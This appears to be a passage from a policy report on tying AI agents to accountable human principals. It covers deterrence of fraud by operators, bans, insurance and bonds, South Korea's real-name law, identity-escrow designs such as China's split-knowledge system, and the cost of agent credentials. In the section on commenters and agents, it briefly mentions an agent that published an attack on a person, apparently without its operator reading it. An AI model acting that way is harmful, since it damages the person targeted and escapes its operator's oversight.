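Whether an operator is hard to identify or unable to pay matters when it can still limit the damage. Suppose a faulty agent has caused €20,000 of losses and will cause another €20,000 unless its operator stops it. An operator that can cover all the losses and has a 20% chance of being identified saves €4,000 on average by stopping the agent. An operator that is certain to be identified but owns only €10,000 saves nothing, because the first losses already exceed what it owns. Binding gives the first operator more reason to act by making identification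 more likely, but it doesn't change the second operator's incentive.

Courts sometimes make up for a low chance of detection by awarding damages greater than the harm, such as punitive damages. To deter a €500 fraud, the sanction must exceed €50,000 if the chance of punishment is 1%, but only €2,500 if it is 20%. By raising the chance of punishment, binding can bring the necessary sanction down to an amount that many more operators could pay.

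Financial penalties can't take more than an operator owns, however many agents it runs, so this limit becomes more of a problem as agents multiply. Suppose an operator with €10,000 gains €50,000 by running 100 fraudulent agents. If it has already moved the proceeds out of reach, it still profits even when it is certain to lose everything else it owns. Prison doesn't depend on assets, and prosecutors have used it against people who lent their identities to remote workers. But courts can't imprison a company, and its owner may live in a country that won't extradite.

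### Bans and successor companies

A ban also deters operators with little money, if it covers the root identity and so removes all their agents at once. In the example of the 100 agents, a ban after the first ten frauds would cut the gain from €50,000 to €5,000, less than the €10,000 the operator would lose.

A ban also takes away future business. Consider a small company that has €1,000 in the bank but expects to earn €5,000 from its agents over the next few years. If punishment includes a lasting ban, the company's expected cost rises from €200 to

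0.2 × (€1,000 + €5,000) = €1,200

and the €500 fraud no longer pays, even though the company could never have paid a large fine.

This works only if the ban lasts. If the owner can set up a new company for €100 and carry on, the ban costs €100 instead of €5,000. The expected cost falls to 0.2 × €1,100 = €220, and the fraud is profitable again. The owner is deterred by the expense of starting again and the time it takes to win customers under a new name. A ban therefore deters an established travel company, which would lose years of good reviews, more than a company set up to run a week of fraud.

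An owner can also empty the old company before anyone sues it. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan note that a company can make itself judgment-proof by selling its assets and distributing the money, and that most American states therefore let creditors pursue former shareholders for a short time after the company dissolves. To use this remedy, a creditor has to know who the shareholders were. Owners can also keep a company poor while it is still operating. New York taxi owners borrowed heavily against their operating licences, their companies' most valuable asset, so that accident victims found little to claim.

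To make a ban last, relying parties would have to apply it to the humans behind the company and check each new root against a list of banned owners. Company credentials such as the vLEI identify officers, who may be nominees. A platform cannot do the check if the scheme hides the principal's name. A ban on owners can also penalize innocent people, such as a minority investor who knew nothing about the fraud.

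### Insurance, bonds and a digital peculium

Some people can't pay for the harm they cause, so governments often make people show in advance that they could pay. Drivers must carry insurance, and companies that transport hazardous waste must often have insurance or enough assets.

Few poor operators would buy insurance voluntarily. If Shavell's defendant with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, 70% of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) shows how requiring insurance can deter harmful activity. Suppose a person with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. The expected harm is $10,000, but the person's expected liability is only $1,000. If the law requires $500,000 of cover, the person must pay a $5,000 premium. Someone who expected to gain $3,000 from the activity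 would go ahead without the requirement but stop with it. Stopping is the better outcome because the expected harm exceeds the gain.

Insurance can also make people more careful, as long as the insurer can see what they do. In the same example, lowering the chance of harm by a tenth of a percentage point saves an uninsured person $100 and takes $500 off an insured person's premium. An insurer could ask for safeguards it can verify, such as spending limits the agent can't change or a log held by an outside company. Binding would help the insurer establish which agents a policy covers.

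Much of what makes an agent safe is harder for an insurer to see. An operator can rewrite the agent's instructions the day after an inspection or stop reading the approval requests. When insurers cannot observe care, insurance tends to make people less careful, because the insurer pays for the harm and the premium leaves them with less money to lose. Shavell finds that it may then be better to require a minimum level of assets instead. Such a requirement also excludes people with little money whose activity would do more good than harm, so the best requirement in his model is always lower than the full harm.

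A bond is money that the operator deposits in advance and forfeits if its agents cause harm. In the running example, an operator must have more than €2,500 at stake before a 20% chance of punishment outweighs a €500 gain. An operator with 100 agents would have to lock up €250,000 if each agent needed its own bond. Sharing one €2,500 bond between them would be far cheaper but would bring back the problem of the ceiling, since the operator would lose only €2,500 even if all 100 agents committed fraud. Somebody also has to hold the money and judge claims against it, including false ones. One advantage of a bond is that victims can collect from it without knowing the operator's name.

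The "digital peculium" attaches such a fund to the agent. In Roman law, a peculium was property that a slave managed, and someone who had done business with the slave could generally recover from the master only up to the value of the peculium. The legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo has suggested a similar fund for robots. Arbel and colleagues propose something close to this, an "A-corp" that pays from its own assets for the harm its AIs cause. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could seize an AI's operating capital to satisfy a judgment. A merchant could look up the size of the fund before deciding whether to deal with the agent.

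The Roman peculium protected the master as much as the creditor. If victims can claim only what is in the fund, a firm with €10 million could put €1,000 into each agent's fund and become as hard to deter as the poorest operator in the table. A peculium improves deterrence only if victims can still pursue the principal for losses the fund doesn't cover, the principal cannot withdraw the money, and the agent cannot spend it on its task.

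### South Korea's real-name law

Nobody has measured how binding affects the operators of AI agents. The closest evidence comes from rules that require people to identify themselves. South Korea ran one of the largest experiments with such rules between 2007 and 2012.

South Korea had required identity checks on election-related websites since 2005. In July 2007 it extended them to the largest websites, after a series of celebrity suicides that many people blamed on malicious comments, as Lee (2012) recounts in *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online*. From 2009 the law applied to any site with more than 100,000 visitors a day, which brought the number of sites to 153. Users usually proved their identity by giving their name and national registration number, which a credit bureau checked. They could still post under a pseudonym while the site kept the identity record. A user posting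 this way closely resembles an AI agent whose principal is known to an issuer but not to everyone the agent meets.

Cho and Kim, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*, counted swear words on a pseudonymous political forum. The share of posts containing swear words fell from 5.16% in the 60 days before the law to 3.71% in the 60 days after. In the same period of 2006, it had risen from 5.95% to 6.68%. The share hardly changed on a newspaper's forum that already displayed real names.

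It is less clear that rude people became more polite. Of the users who had sworn in the month before the law, 32% swore again in the month after, compared with 30% of a similar group a year earlier. Users in general were also less likely to return to the forum (31% compared with 37%), so some of the improvement may reflect a change in who was posting. The average number of posts per day fell from 462 to 388 in the first three weeks, although over six months participation seemed to depend more on what was in the news. *The Implementation and Effects of Real Name Verification Policy*, a study of the portal Daum, also found a short-term fall in the number of comments.

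Other results were worse for the law. Poynter (2012) cites a study by South Korea's communications regulator in which malicious comments fell by only 0.9%. *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (Cho and Kwon, 2015) covers 13,219 political comments on 26 news sites during the election campaign of April 2012. By then the government had announced it would drop the law, and 21 of the sites had stopped checking identities. On the five that still checked, 18.1% of comments contained abusive language, compared with 11.5% on the others. The gap remained after commenters were matched by how much they wrote, but with only five sites in one group, it could easily reflect who read those sites.

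Cho and Kwon also compared ways of logging in. About 10.7% of comments from people who used a social media account, which let readers click through to their profile, were abusive, compared with 17.0% of comments from everyone else. People chose how to log in, so those who used social media may have been politer to begin with. Still, the result suggests that commenters may care more about what readers can see than about a record that only the authorities can request.

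The identity records became a security risk. In July 2011, hackers stole the personal details of a reported 35 million people from SK Communications, which ran the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld. Inside Privacy's *South Korea plans to end requirements for internet users* says the real-name law made the breach worse. Within weeks, a government ministry was preparing to abolish the system, according to *S. Korea plans to scrap online real name system* (2011).

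In *2010 Heon Ma 47, 252 (consolidated)*, the Constitutional Court of Korea unanimously struck down the law on 23 August 2012. The judges found no evidence, even in the regulator's research, that it had significantly reduced defamatory or insulting posts. They noted that users could move to foreign websites that the law didn't reach, and that police could often trace an offender through an internet address anyway. Someone who used another person's name and registration number would be as hard to identify with the law as without it. The Court weighed these weak benefits against the loss of anonymous speech, the risk of leaks, and the exclusion of foreigners and overseas Koreans who had no registration number.

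The Court later upheld identity checks on the message boards of public institutions in its *Case on Identity Verification System on Message Boards of Public Institutions* (2022), so it has not rejected such checks in general.

### SIM registration

Many countries require people to show identification when they buy a SIM card. A phone number, like an agent's key, is an identifier that is easy to get and lets somebody act at a distance. South Korea's Constitutional Court upheld such a rule in its *Case on Identity Verification of Potential Subscribers to Mobile Communications Services* (2019), but the court was deciding whether the rule was lawful, not whether it reduced crime.

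There is little evidence that registering mobile users reduces crime. Mexico introduced a national register in 2009 and abandoned it about three years later. The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, has said the register did not help prevent or investigate crimes, though its members have an interest in avoiding the cost of registration.

The Cambridge index of fake-account prices gives a better idea of how SIM rules affect c. Verifying an account with a Japanese number cost almost five dollars more than with a British one, partly because Japan checks SIM buyers more strictly. If the price of the €50 straw in the earlier example rose by a similar amount, the expected cost of the fraud would rise from €150 to about €155, still far below the €500 gain.

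### From commenters to agents

The Korean law was aimed at the person typing, who could reconsider a comment before posting it. With an AI agent, the threat of identification has to work through the operator, who may set stricter limits or read more of what the agent publishes. MJ Rathbun's operator denied ordering or reading the attack on Shambaugh. If that is true, knowing that others could trace the agent might have led the operator to check on it more often, but could not have made them reconsider a post they didn't know about.

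Fraudsters also have a stronger reason to evade the rules than most angry commenters do, because they stand to make money. Someone who posts an angry comment on a news article is unlikely to have bought a stolen identity beforehand. The modest improvement that Cho and Kim measured may therefore overstate how much identification would deter organised fraud, and may be a better guide to its effect on operators who cause trouble without planning to.

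The data breach suggests that a binding system can itself change c, which the deterrence formula treats as fixed. Every site or issuer that stores identity records is a possible source of stolen identities. A theft on the Korean scale would increase the supply of straws and probably lower their price, so a badly protected binding system could make evasion cheaper for the people it is meant to deter.

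Evasion by moving abroad may be less of a problem with agents than it was with Korean web users, who could switch to foreign sites. A merchant can require a credential wherever the agent runs, and the agent cannot buy there without one. Binding therefore has more force in commerce than in public debate, where people can post elsewhere.

### Malicious, careless and diligent operators

A malicious operator can plan to evade identification, for example by hiring a straw, someone who registers the agent in their own name. Binding deters this operator only if straws are expensive or likely to reveal who hired them, and if the operator has something to lose. It is more likely to deter opportunists, such as a shop owner who might cheat under a false name but wouldn't take the trouble to find a straw.

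A careless operator doesn't expect to cause harm, so it has little reason to hide, and binding could make its identification almost certain. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of causing €100,000 of harm in a year, and supervision costing €2,000 in staff time would halve that risk. Supervision is worthwhile because it prevents €5,000 of expected harm. But if the operator has assets of €30,000 and only a 1% chance of being identified, its expected liability without supervision is €30, and it won't spend €2,000 to reduce that.

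If binding makes identification certain, whether the operator supervises depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, the operator pays for any harm, up to its €30,000 in assets. Its expected cost is €3,000 without supervision and €3,500 with it (€2,000 for the supervision plus €1,500 in remaining liability), so it still doesn't supervise. Under a negligence rule, an operator that supervises owes nothing for harm. Its expected cost is €3,000 without supervision but only €2,000 with it, so it supervises. Shavell proves more generally that people with limited assets may take proper care under a negligence rule when they would not under strict liability.

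Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan point out that a negligent defendant can escape liability by showing that the accident would have happened anyway. In this example, half of the accidents would have happened despite supervision. If the operator can prove which ones, its expected liability for carelessness falls to €1,500, and supervision is again not worth the money. This defence could be common with AI agents, since even well-supervised ones make unpredictable mistakes.

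In this example, under the simple negligence rule, the operator supervises only if victims can identify it in more than two out of three cases. A 20% chance of identification, which was enough to deter a fraud in the table, would not get the careless operator to supervise.

A diligent operator already supervises its agents, so identification changes little about how it behaves. It does make the operator easier to sue, including for harm that no reasonable supervision would have prevented. If the worst operators hide behind straw principals, claimants may concentrate on the operators they can find, and some careful firms may use agents less. However, a diligent operator can also show a merchant or an insurer a good record under its own name, which may earn it higher spending limits or a lower premium.

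## Privacy: binding an agent without naming its principal

A good record helps a diligent operator only if merchants can recognise its agents from one order to the next. This also lets merchants profile the person behind the agents. Several designs try to limit this profiling by proving to a merchant that an agent has a verified principal without revealing the principal's name.

### What a visible binding exposes

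Flanagan expects agents to reveal much more about people than the browsing that websites and data brokers have tracked for years. Browsing data may show that someone visited several airline websites, while an agent's instructions could show that she wants a flight that suits a medical condition, costs less than a certain amount and gets her to a job interview without her employer finding out.

Suppose Ana is this traveller. The airline needs to know that she can pay and perhaps that she needs a certain seat, but it doesn't need to know about the interview. A delegation credential that listed all her limits would include her latest acceptable arrival time and her maximum price, and the audit logs that some engineers want agents to keep would begin with her original request. More complete records would help an investigator more, but they would also reveal more to anyone else who obtained them.

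Ana's clinic knows about her condition, a recruiter knows about the interview, and the airline knows about the trip. If one agent deals with all three and signs everything with the same key, anyone who obtains the three sets of logs can match the entries. Starting a new agent for each task doesn't solve this, because Ana signs every delegation credential with her own key, so that key appears in every chain. Flanagan warns that software can be identified as an agent without identifying its user, but that the information that services exchange to trust the agent could reveal who the user is. Her other examples include a person whose disability makes websites hard to use and a contractor who doesn't want current clients to know she is looking for other work.

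South and colleagues suggest giving an assistant separate credentials for separate contexts, such as work and home. A service could then refuse an action that crossed the boundary, for example using information from work documents to fill in a personal form. This separates the permissions, but anyone who sees both credentials can still link them if both contain Ana's name or key.

### A verified principal without a name

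He et al. distinguish between association and disclosure. Association means that somebody has verified an agent's principal and recorded the link. Disclosure means telling a particular party who the principal is. Most binding proposals do both at once, but association is possible without disclosure. For example, Ana's bank could sign a statement that a particular key belongs to a customer whose passport it has checked, without naming her.

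Whether that is enough depends on the transaction. An airline has to know who is flying, but a shop that sells Ana's agent an e-book about job interviews needs only payment and perhaps some assurance that it could pursue somebody if the payment turned out to be fraudulent.

The idea is much older than AI agents. The cryptographer David Chaum argued in 1985 that transaction systems could prevent abuse without identifying every user, and Joe Kilian and Erez Petrank coined the term "identity escrow" in 1998. Researchers have since developed several ways to store the withheld name, which differ mainly in who can reveal it.

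### User control, state escrow and shared keys

Under user control, Ana keeps her credentials in a digital wallet and decides what to show each service. The EU's identity wallet works this way. In *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) propose a similar system for agents, with identifiers that holders create from public keys. They argue that a central registrar is a poor fit for software that people can copy and retire at machine speed.

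He and colleagues object that accountability then becomes voluntary, since Ana can choose to disclose nothing. If she refuses or disappears, the design gives a court no built-in way to get her name. They also think it is impractical for a user to approve each disclosure when an agent makes thousands of decisions. The second objection seems weaker, because Ana could set standing rules for what her wallet may show.

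Even with user control, someone may be able to track Ana. EU law forbids issuers from obtaining data that would let them track a wallet user's transactions, unless the user authorises it. But He et al. point out that the wallet's current credential formats include an issuer signature that is the same every time the wallet presents the credential. An issuer that obtained a shop's records could recognise its own signature and connect the purchase to Ana. The wallet can use a different copy of the credential for each shop, which stops shops from matching signatures, but the issuer signed every copy and could still recognise them. More advanced cryptography lets a wallet prove that it has a valid signature without revealing the signature.

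Under state escrow, a public body holds the name and releases it only through a legal process. Shops and platforms never see it, and Ana cannot block its release, but she has to trust the state.

A threshold scheme shares the power to reveal a name among n parties, any k of which must cooperate. Suppose an issuer encrypts Ana's name with a secret number s and wants any two of three institutions to be able to recover it. It picks a random number a and draws the line

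f(x) = s + a·x

If s is 1,234 and a is 166, the institutions receive f(1) = 1,400, f(2) = 1,566 and f(3) = 1,732. Any two of these points determine the line, and its value at x = 0 is the secret. With only one point, a line can be drawn through any possible secret. To require k institutions instead of two, the issuer uses a polynomial of degree k − 1. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime, so that a single share reveals nothing about s. Some also let each institution decrypt its part separately, so that nobody assembles s.

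A higher k makes collusion harder but traces easier to block. With three out of five, a trace can go ahead if two institutions are offline or refuse, but three dishonest ones can unmask anybody. With five out of five, a single refusal blocks any trace, even one a court has properly ordered.

He and his colleagues concede that a threshold scheme protects people from abuse better than the system they helped to build. Their practical reservations are that institutions across a whole country would have to manage, replace and recover their shares of the keys, and that the state would probably appoint all of those institutions. The mathematics doesn't require state appointees, so a country could choose to give shares to a bar association or a foreign regulator.

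Computing time does not look like the obstacle. *Unlinkable and Decentralized Credential Management for Agentic AI* (2026) describes a test on Hyperledger Fabric, a blockchain platform, in which generating a key jointly took 8.35 seconds and issuing a credential took 9.7 milliseconds. Those figures don't cover revealing names, and a test of this kind doesn't address the hard problem of getting real institutions to look after their shares for decades.

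| Design | Who can reveal the name | If the principal refuses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| User control | The principal | No built-in way to get the name | Victims depend on the wrongdoer's consent |
| State escrow | The state | A trace can go ahead | Little protection from the state itself |
| k-of-n threshold | Any k of the n parties | A trace can go ahead if k parties agree | Difficult to run, and only as independent as its members |

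He and colleagues choose between the designs by asking who poses the greater threat to the principal. They favor escrow if the threat is companies that exploit personal data, because those companies then don't hold the names, and user control if it is the state. The legal stakes of the agent's actions and the quality of the courts can also change the choice. Where courts cannot restrain the body that traces people, the recommendation is "do not deploy escrow here".

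People in the same country can want privacy from different parties, but a national system gives them all the same design. A shopkeeper may worry most about a platform that copies her bestselling products, and a journalist about the police.

### China's split-knowledge system

China's national agent-identity system uses escrow but divides the information between two state bodies. The Ministry of Public Security, which oversees the police, runs a national service for verifying people online and holds their names. The State Information Center, which belongs to the country's economic planning agency, holds the links between verified people and their agents. A joint venture majority-owned by the Center operates the agent service. A third body, the China Internet Network Information Center, gives each agent an address that looks like an email address.

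The ministry's service already works this way for people. It can confirm to a website that a user is real without sharing her name, and a regulation in force since July 2025 bars platforms that use the service from demanding her name. According to the South China Morning Post's *Blockchain-managed IDs arrive in China with new government-backed scheme*, an earlier scheme called RealDID was also meant to let only the government hold identifying information. Its backers expected to issue 5 million identities through 2024.

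Suppose Mei, a shopkeeper in Hangzhou, wants an agent to order stock for her.

1. Mei opens the Center's app, which sends her to the ministry's service for a face and liveness check.
2. The ministry's service tells the Center that she is a real person and supplies a pairwise reference. This number always stands for Mei in the ministry's dealings with the Center. Any other organisation would receive a different number for her.
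3. The Center gives Mei a digital identifier without learning her name.
4. She installs the Center's connector, a small program, on her own computer, phone or cloud account, and registers the agent's public key.
5. The Center signs a credential stating that a verified principal stands behind this key. The credential contains neither her name nor the pairwise reference.

Mei repeats only the last two steps for each additional agent. He et al. focus on individuals like her because a company's identity is mostly public.

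When Mei's agent places an order with a wholesaler that requires accountability, it presents a new proof generated from the credential for that call. The wholesaler's software verifies the proof and keeps it. The wholesaler learns that the agent has a verified principal, and any attributes the proof is set to show, but not who Mei is.

A service could instead ask for one proof per session, or for a signature on every message. More frequent proofs tie more of an agent's actions to it, but they also let the service link more of those actions to each other. Even at one proof per call, the stored records amount to what He and colleagues call a "subpoenable metadata corpus", showing which agents used which services and when. Anything an agent does outside these calls leaves no proof, so an investigator would need ordinary evidence to connect it with the agent. Sub-agents that run through Mei's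 connector can share the parent's key, in which case the proofs identify the group but not which agent acted.

Suppose the agent defrauds the wholesaler. An investigating authority takes the stored proof and orders the Center to hand over the agent's pairwise reference. The authority then orders the ministry to look up the name for that reference.

| Who | What they hold | What they lack |
|---|---|---|
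| Ministry of Public Security | Pairwise reference and Mei's name | Her agents |
| State Information Center | Pairwise reference, Mei's identifier, and her agents' keys and addresses | Her name |
| Wholesaler | The agent's address and proofs of its calls | The reference and her name |
| Investigating authority, after both orders | The agent and Mei's name | |

Splitting the records means that a single breach exposes less than it would if they were all in one database. A hacker or a corrupt employee at the Center could copy every record there and still have no names. A thief who broke into the ministry's database would get names, as the Korean hackers did in 2011, but could not tell which agents belonged to whom. The ministry can presumably still see which people have signed up to bind agents, because it creates a reference for each of them.

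He and colleagues test the design against three objections that Harold Abelson and other security researchers have raised to giving governments access to encrypted data: that it creates a single valuable target for attackers, makes systems dangerously complicated and sets a precedent for other governments. They think the split answers the first objection and partly answers the second, but accept that it does nothing about the third.

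### No launch report and no measurements

In July 2026, He and colleagues wrote that the system had been built, was working in internal tests and would open to the public in the third quarter. By early December, neither the operators nor the press appeared to have reported a launch, and no figures on its use were public.

Other Chinese schemes with similar names have started, but they are not evidence that the split-knowledge system has launched. Yicai's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) reports that more than 2,000 agents in key industries received identity codes at a ceremony in July, but does not connect the codes with that system. The Securities Times's *中国信通院智能体标识与身份网络面向社会开放接入* reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology has opened its own agent-identity network to the public. The Academy is not among the bodies that run the split-knowledge system.

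He and colleagues have promised to publish the number of agents and principals, the number of times authorities trace somebody, and an account of at least one failure. They will give some figures only as ranges and withhold others as government data. They have also committed not to treat a low number of traces as a success, since it could mean that the system deters misuse, is new, or is hardly used.

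These commitments matter because outsiders can't test a closed government system, and the people describing it have a stake in it. Yifan He is the founder and chief executive of Red Date Technology, which helped develop the platform and owns part of the joint venture. His co-authors work for the State Information Center, the internet registry and the service that verifies companies. They describe the mechanism in detail and are unusually frank about its faults, but no independent party has confirmed their account.

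### What the split does not prevent

The most serious limit is that both bodies belong to one state, which can order each of them to hand over its half. Law and procedure restrict such orders, but no technical control would block an improper order or a demand for all the records at once. Both databases contain the pairwise reference, so an authority that obtained both in full could match every agent with a name through a routine database operation.

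Nobody can fully audit the traces. The Center can record which reference it gave out and on whose authority, and the ministry can record which reference it looked up. An inspector would need both records to follow a trace from agent to name, and would then hold the combination that the design keeps apart. He and colleagues therefore withdraw any claim that every trace is auditable. They later call the route by which a state compels disclosure "auditable" when they compare their system with the EU's wallet, but the withdrawal fits the design better.

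They suggest published statistics on tracing and an oversight body with the power to compare the two logs. Even simple totals could reveal discrepancies without naming anyone. For example, if the ministry had looked up 1,000 references in a month and the Center had released only 900, somebody should explain the other 100.

The system does not tell Mei that an authority has traced her. He et al. explain that only the authority could do so, because neither agency knows that a person has been identified. This argument is persuasive for the Center but not for the ministry, which looks up her name and hands it over. The ministry also knows that it created the reference for the Center, so it could tell that the inquiry concerned her agents. Notifying her later, once doing so could no longer harm an investigation, seems technically possible.

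The Center can also build a profile of Mei without knowing who she is, since all her agents share one pairwise reference. He and colleagues describe this profile as "one compelled disclosure away from a name". A separate reference for each agent would prevent this profiling but make it harder to trace or block all of one person's agents together.

Services can build profiles too. An agent's address is public and the same everywhere, so if Ana used this system and sent one agent to the clinic, the recruiter and the airline, they could still match their records. The airline needs her name, which would then identify her in the combined records. He and colleagues make the same point about an agent that books one household's appointments or trades one firm's stock. Ana could avoid the problem by using a different agent for each service, because the proofs don't show that two agents have the same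 principal.

Authorities may also use tracing beyond its original purpose. He and colleagues summarize the combined objections to their own system as "state legibility of the agent economy with privacy as its business-facing surface". They reply that binding is voluntary, that businesses never receive names, and that neither agency can identify anyone alone. They conclude that the design is defensible only where something credibly constrains the tracing authority.

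They decline to say whether China meets that condition. In 2017 Zhou Qiang, then president of China's Supreme People's Court, publicly rejected judicial independence as a false Western idea, so it is hard to argue that the courts would stand up to the police on a politically sensitive trace. The design's protection against companies, which a shopkeeper like Mei may care about more, does not depend on judicial independence.

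Binding could also stop being voluntary. Winston Ma (2026), in *Beijing Signal · 29 June 2026 · The Agent’s Architecture*, reports that the authorities have confirmed they will later make China's standard for agent identity codes mandatory. The standard is separate from the split-knowledge system, so this alone would not require anyone to register a face with the ministry. But services would find it easier to demand proof of a principal once every agent had a code.

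### Recognising a returning offender

If the wholesaler blocks the agent that defrauded it, Mei can link a new one within minutes, and the wholesaler won't be able to tell that it is hers. He and colleagues admit that their design weakens the usual ways platforms protect themselves. A platform can't ban a person, recognize a returning offender, or let a reputation build up across several agents. Honest principals lose as well, because a shopkeeper with three years of prompt payments has to start again whenever she replaces her agent. The registry can cut off all of a principal's agents, but only after a government request.

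Hiding names doesn't have to cost this much. A system could give each service its own permanent pseudonym for each principal, computed as

P = H(secret, service)

where H is a hash and the secret belongs to the principal's root identity. The wholesaler would see the same P whenever one of Mei's agents placed an order, so it could ban her or reward her loyalty without knowing her name. A second wholesaler would see a different P and could not compare notes with the first. German identity cards have a function of this kind for people. The ministry's pairwise references follow the same principle, but they stop at the Center, and merchants receive nothing equivalent.

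Mei would give up some privacy, because each service could tell which of the agents using it were hers. The secret would also have to stay the same when she replaced her phone or keys. Otherwise, she could get a new pseudonym by claiming to have lost them. A banned customer could still return by using a straw principal.

### Finding out whom to sue

A cheated merchant can demand payment the same day if the credential shows the principal's name, but under escrow the merchant must first persuade an authority to start a trace. He and colleagues defend this requirement because nosy platforms and rival traders could also use any tool that let victims unmask principals. They accept the added burden on victims as a consequence of keeping names from businesses, and say that readers who find it too great should reject the model.

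The threshold for unmasking a principal depends on which cases qualify. He and colleagues say their form of accountability is meant for fraud, injury and breach of contract, but when discussing how surveillance powers tend to expand, they cite civil disputes as an example of tracing that has spread beyond serious crime. An unpaid invoice is a civil dispute. If the rules exclude it, the wholesaler can prove the order is genuine but has nobody to sue. Including it would let the authorities unmask people over quite small matters. In China there is a further obstacle, because a civil claimant must normally identify a specific defendant before a court will accept the case.

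All three designs work worst for small claims. A merchant owed €300 will not spend €1,000 on lawyers to learn a name, and five institutions in a threshold scheme would be unlikely to convene over that sum. If few victims pursue a trace, the chance of punishment stays low and binding deters less fraud than the technology would allow. A bond or payment guarantee would suit losses of this size better, with tracing reserved for larger frauds.

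### Recognition across borders

Suppose Mei's agent orders parts from a supplier in Chicago. With the Center's public key, the supplier's software could verify the agent's proof as easily as a Chinese wholesaler's could. But if Mei doesn't pay, an American court has no power over the two Chinese agencies that together could name her. A Chinese agent identity in Europe, He and colleagues write, is like a Chinese identity card at a border, genuine but not valid for travel. They know of no agreement between countries to recognise each other's agent identities. SESEC reported in July 2026 that there was no international consensus on how to manage agent identities.

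He and colleagues predict that this will get worse, with the agent economy splitting between countries with a strong rule of law and countries without one. They argue that this will happen because the first group must not answer the second group's requests for names unless those requests have gone through an equally fair process. They propose testing their framework against the future pattern of recognition agreements.

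The first half of this is a recommendation, and governments may not follow it. The United States and China have had an agreement on legal assistance in criminal cases since 2001, which allows each side to refuse certain requests. Under agreements like this, two countries can cooperate in some cases and not in others. An American issuer might have to name the principal behind a large fraud at China's request, while the US government might refuse a request about a dissident's agent.

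The prediction also conflates two kinds of recognition. Accepting a foreign credential is a commercial decision, and the supplier in Chicago may accept Mei's if her bank guarantees the payment. But governments and courts decide whether to reveal a name to a foreign authority. Trade between agents could continue for years with hardly any of this second kind of recognition, much as shops accept foreign cards without expecting to sue foreign cardholders. Its absence would first affect purchases that nobody will guarantee.

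Where recognition breaks down, the divide between countries may follow technical standards and trade relations more closely than the quality of courts. Yicai reports that China has published its agent standards in English, plans Russian and Arabic versions, and wants to promote them with partners such as the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). In November, Zetrix AI (2026), a Malaysian blockchain company, announced a know-your-agent service developed with the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. A joint commercial service doesn't commit either government to reveal names to the other. But ASEAN includes Singapore, whose courts do well in international rankings of the rule of law. If Singapore agreed to answer Chinese tracing requests without demanding safeguards like its own, that would count against the prediction. If it accepted Chinese credentials in trade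 but refused the requests, He and colleagues would be right about disclosing names but wrong about the agent economy as a whole.

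## Small operators and anonymous participants

Mei can bind her agent because the Chinese state accepts her documents and runs the issuer. In most countries, someone with an agent would have to find an issuer that merchants trust, pay for the check and look after the keys. This is a minor burden for a large company, but for a hobbyist it can outweigh everything the agent saves. Some people can't meet the conditions, however much they pay.

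### What a credential costs

Suppose Jonas repairs old radios in his spare time, sells a few, and wants an agent on his home computer to buy the parts. Because he trades, he could apply for a Legal Entity Identifier (LEI). RapidLEI's *Legal Entity Identifier Cost & Registration Fees* quotes prices from €70 a year, and GLEIF requires every holder to renew annually. LEI Register, another seller, advertises $75 for one year or $55 a year over five. A verifiable LEI (vLEI) costs more because the applicant needs an LEI first. GLEIF's *Get a vLEI* explains that each issuer sets its own fees, so there is no standard price.

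No credential made specifically for agents has a settled price either, so for comparison the table includes the accounts that Google requires of Android app developers.

| Credential | Price | What the applicant needs |
|---|---|---|
| LEI | From about €70 a year | An organisation, or a person acting in business |
| vLEI | An LEI plus the issuer's own fees | Representatives who pass identity checks and a live session |
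| Android developer account, full | $25 on registration | Government ID, and for organisations a business number and an official document |
| Android developer account, limited | Free | A Google account and a payments profile with a legal name and address |
| Self-published key for signing web requests | Free | A web address at which to publish the key |

The time involved can cost more than the fee. According to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, an organisation that lacks the required business number can get one free, but may wait up to 28 days. If F is the annual fee, h the hours of work, w the value of an hour and n the number of transactions, binding costs

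(F + h × w) / n

per transaction. Say Jonas spends five hours a year on renewals and keys, at €30 an hour. With the €70 fee he pays €220, which comes to €11 for each of his 20 purchases. Marta's firm might spend 20 hours at €40, or €870 in all, but over 10,000 orders that is less than 9 cents each. If the agent saves Jonas €5 a purchase, he is better off buying the parts himself.

Raising the fee would drive out people like Jonas long before it troubled an organised fraudster, who can spread it over a thousand agents.

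Jonas also takes on more legal risk than Marta. As a sole trader, he could lose his savings and possibly his house over his agent's mistakes, whereas Marta's firm is a limited company. He could form a company too, but that would mean more paperwork. He also keeps his private key on the same computer his agent uses to read strangers' web pages, while a firm can afford separate hardware and someone to run it. Losing a key can be as bad as having it stolen. Google warns developers that they cannot register an existing app if they have lost the key that signed it.

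Some people can't pass identity verification however much care or money they put into it. The World Bank estimated in the early 2020s that about 850 million people had no official identification. Others have documents that an issuer won't accept, as overseas Koreans found under the real-name law. Google exempts sanctioned countries from its checks so that developers can keep distributing apps there, but the exemption doesn't give those developers a credential they could use elsewhere.

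### Who decides which agents count

An operator with good documents still needs somebody to recognise those documents. Visa and Mastercard each keep their own directory of approved agents. On the wider web, the most contested list is run by Cloudflare, which carries traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites.

Cloudflare announced its "signed agents" programme in August 2025. According to Lee's *The age of agents*, an agent qualifies if end users generally direct it, the platform it runs on signs its web requests, and it complies with Cloudflare's policy. Operators apply through a form in Cloudflare's dashboard. The first members were ChatGPT's agent, Block's open-source agent Goose, and two companies that rent out browsers for agents, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare planned to let its larger customers admit or block the whole group with one rule.

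Critics objected within days. Ingram's *Does Cloudflare want to protect the web or control it?* quotes a post by Jordi Montes, a programmer who compared the programme to a border checkpoint and wrote, "We need protocols, not gatekeepers." Montes wanted chains of delegation that anyone could verify without one company's approval. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, raised similar concerns. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, accepted that signed requests were the right basis but thought the design made Cloudflare both the arbiter and the gateway.

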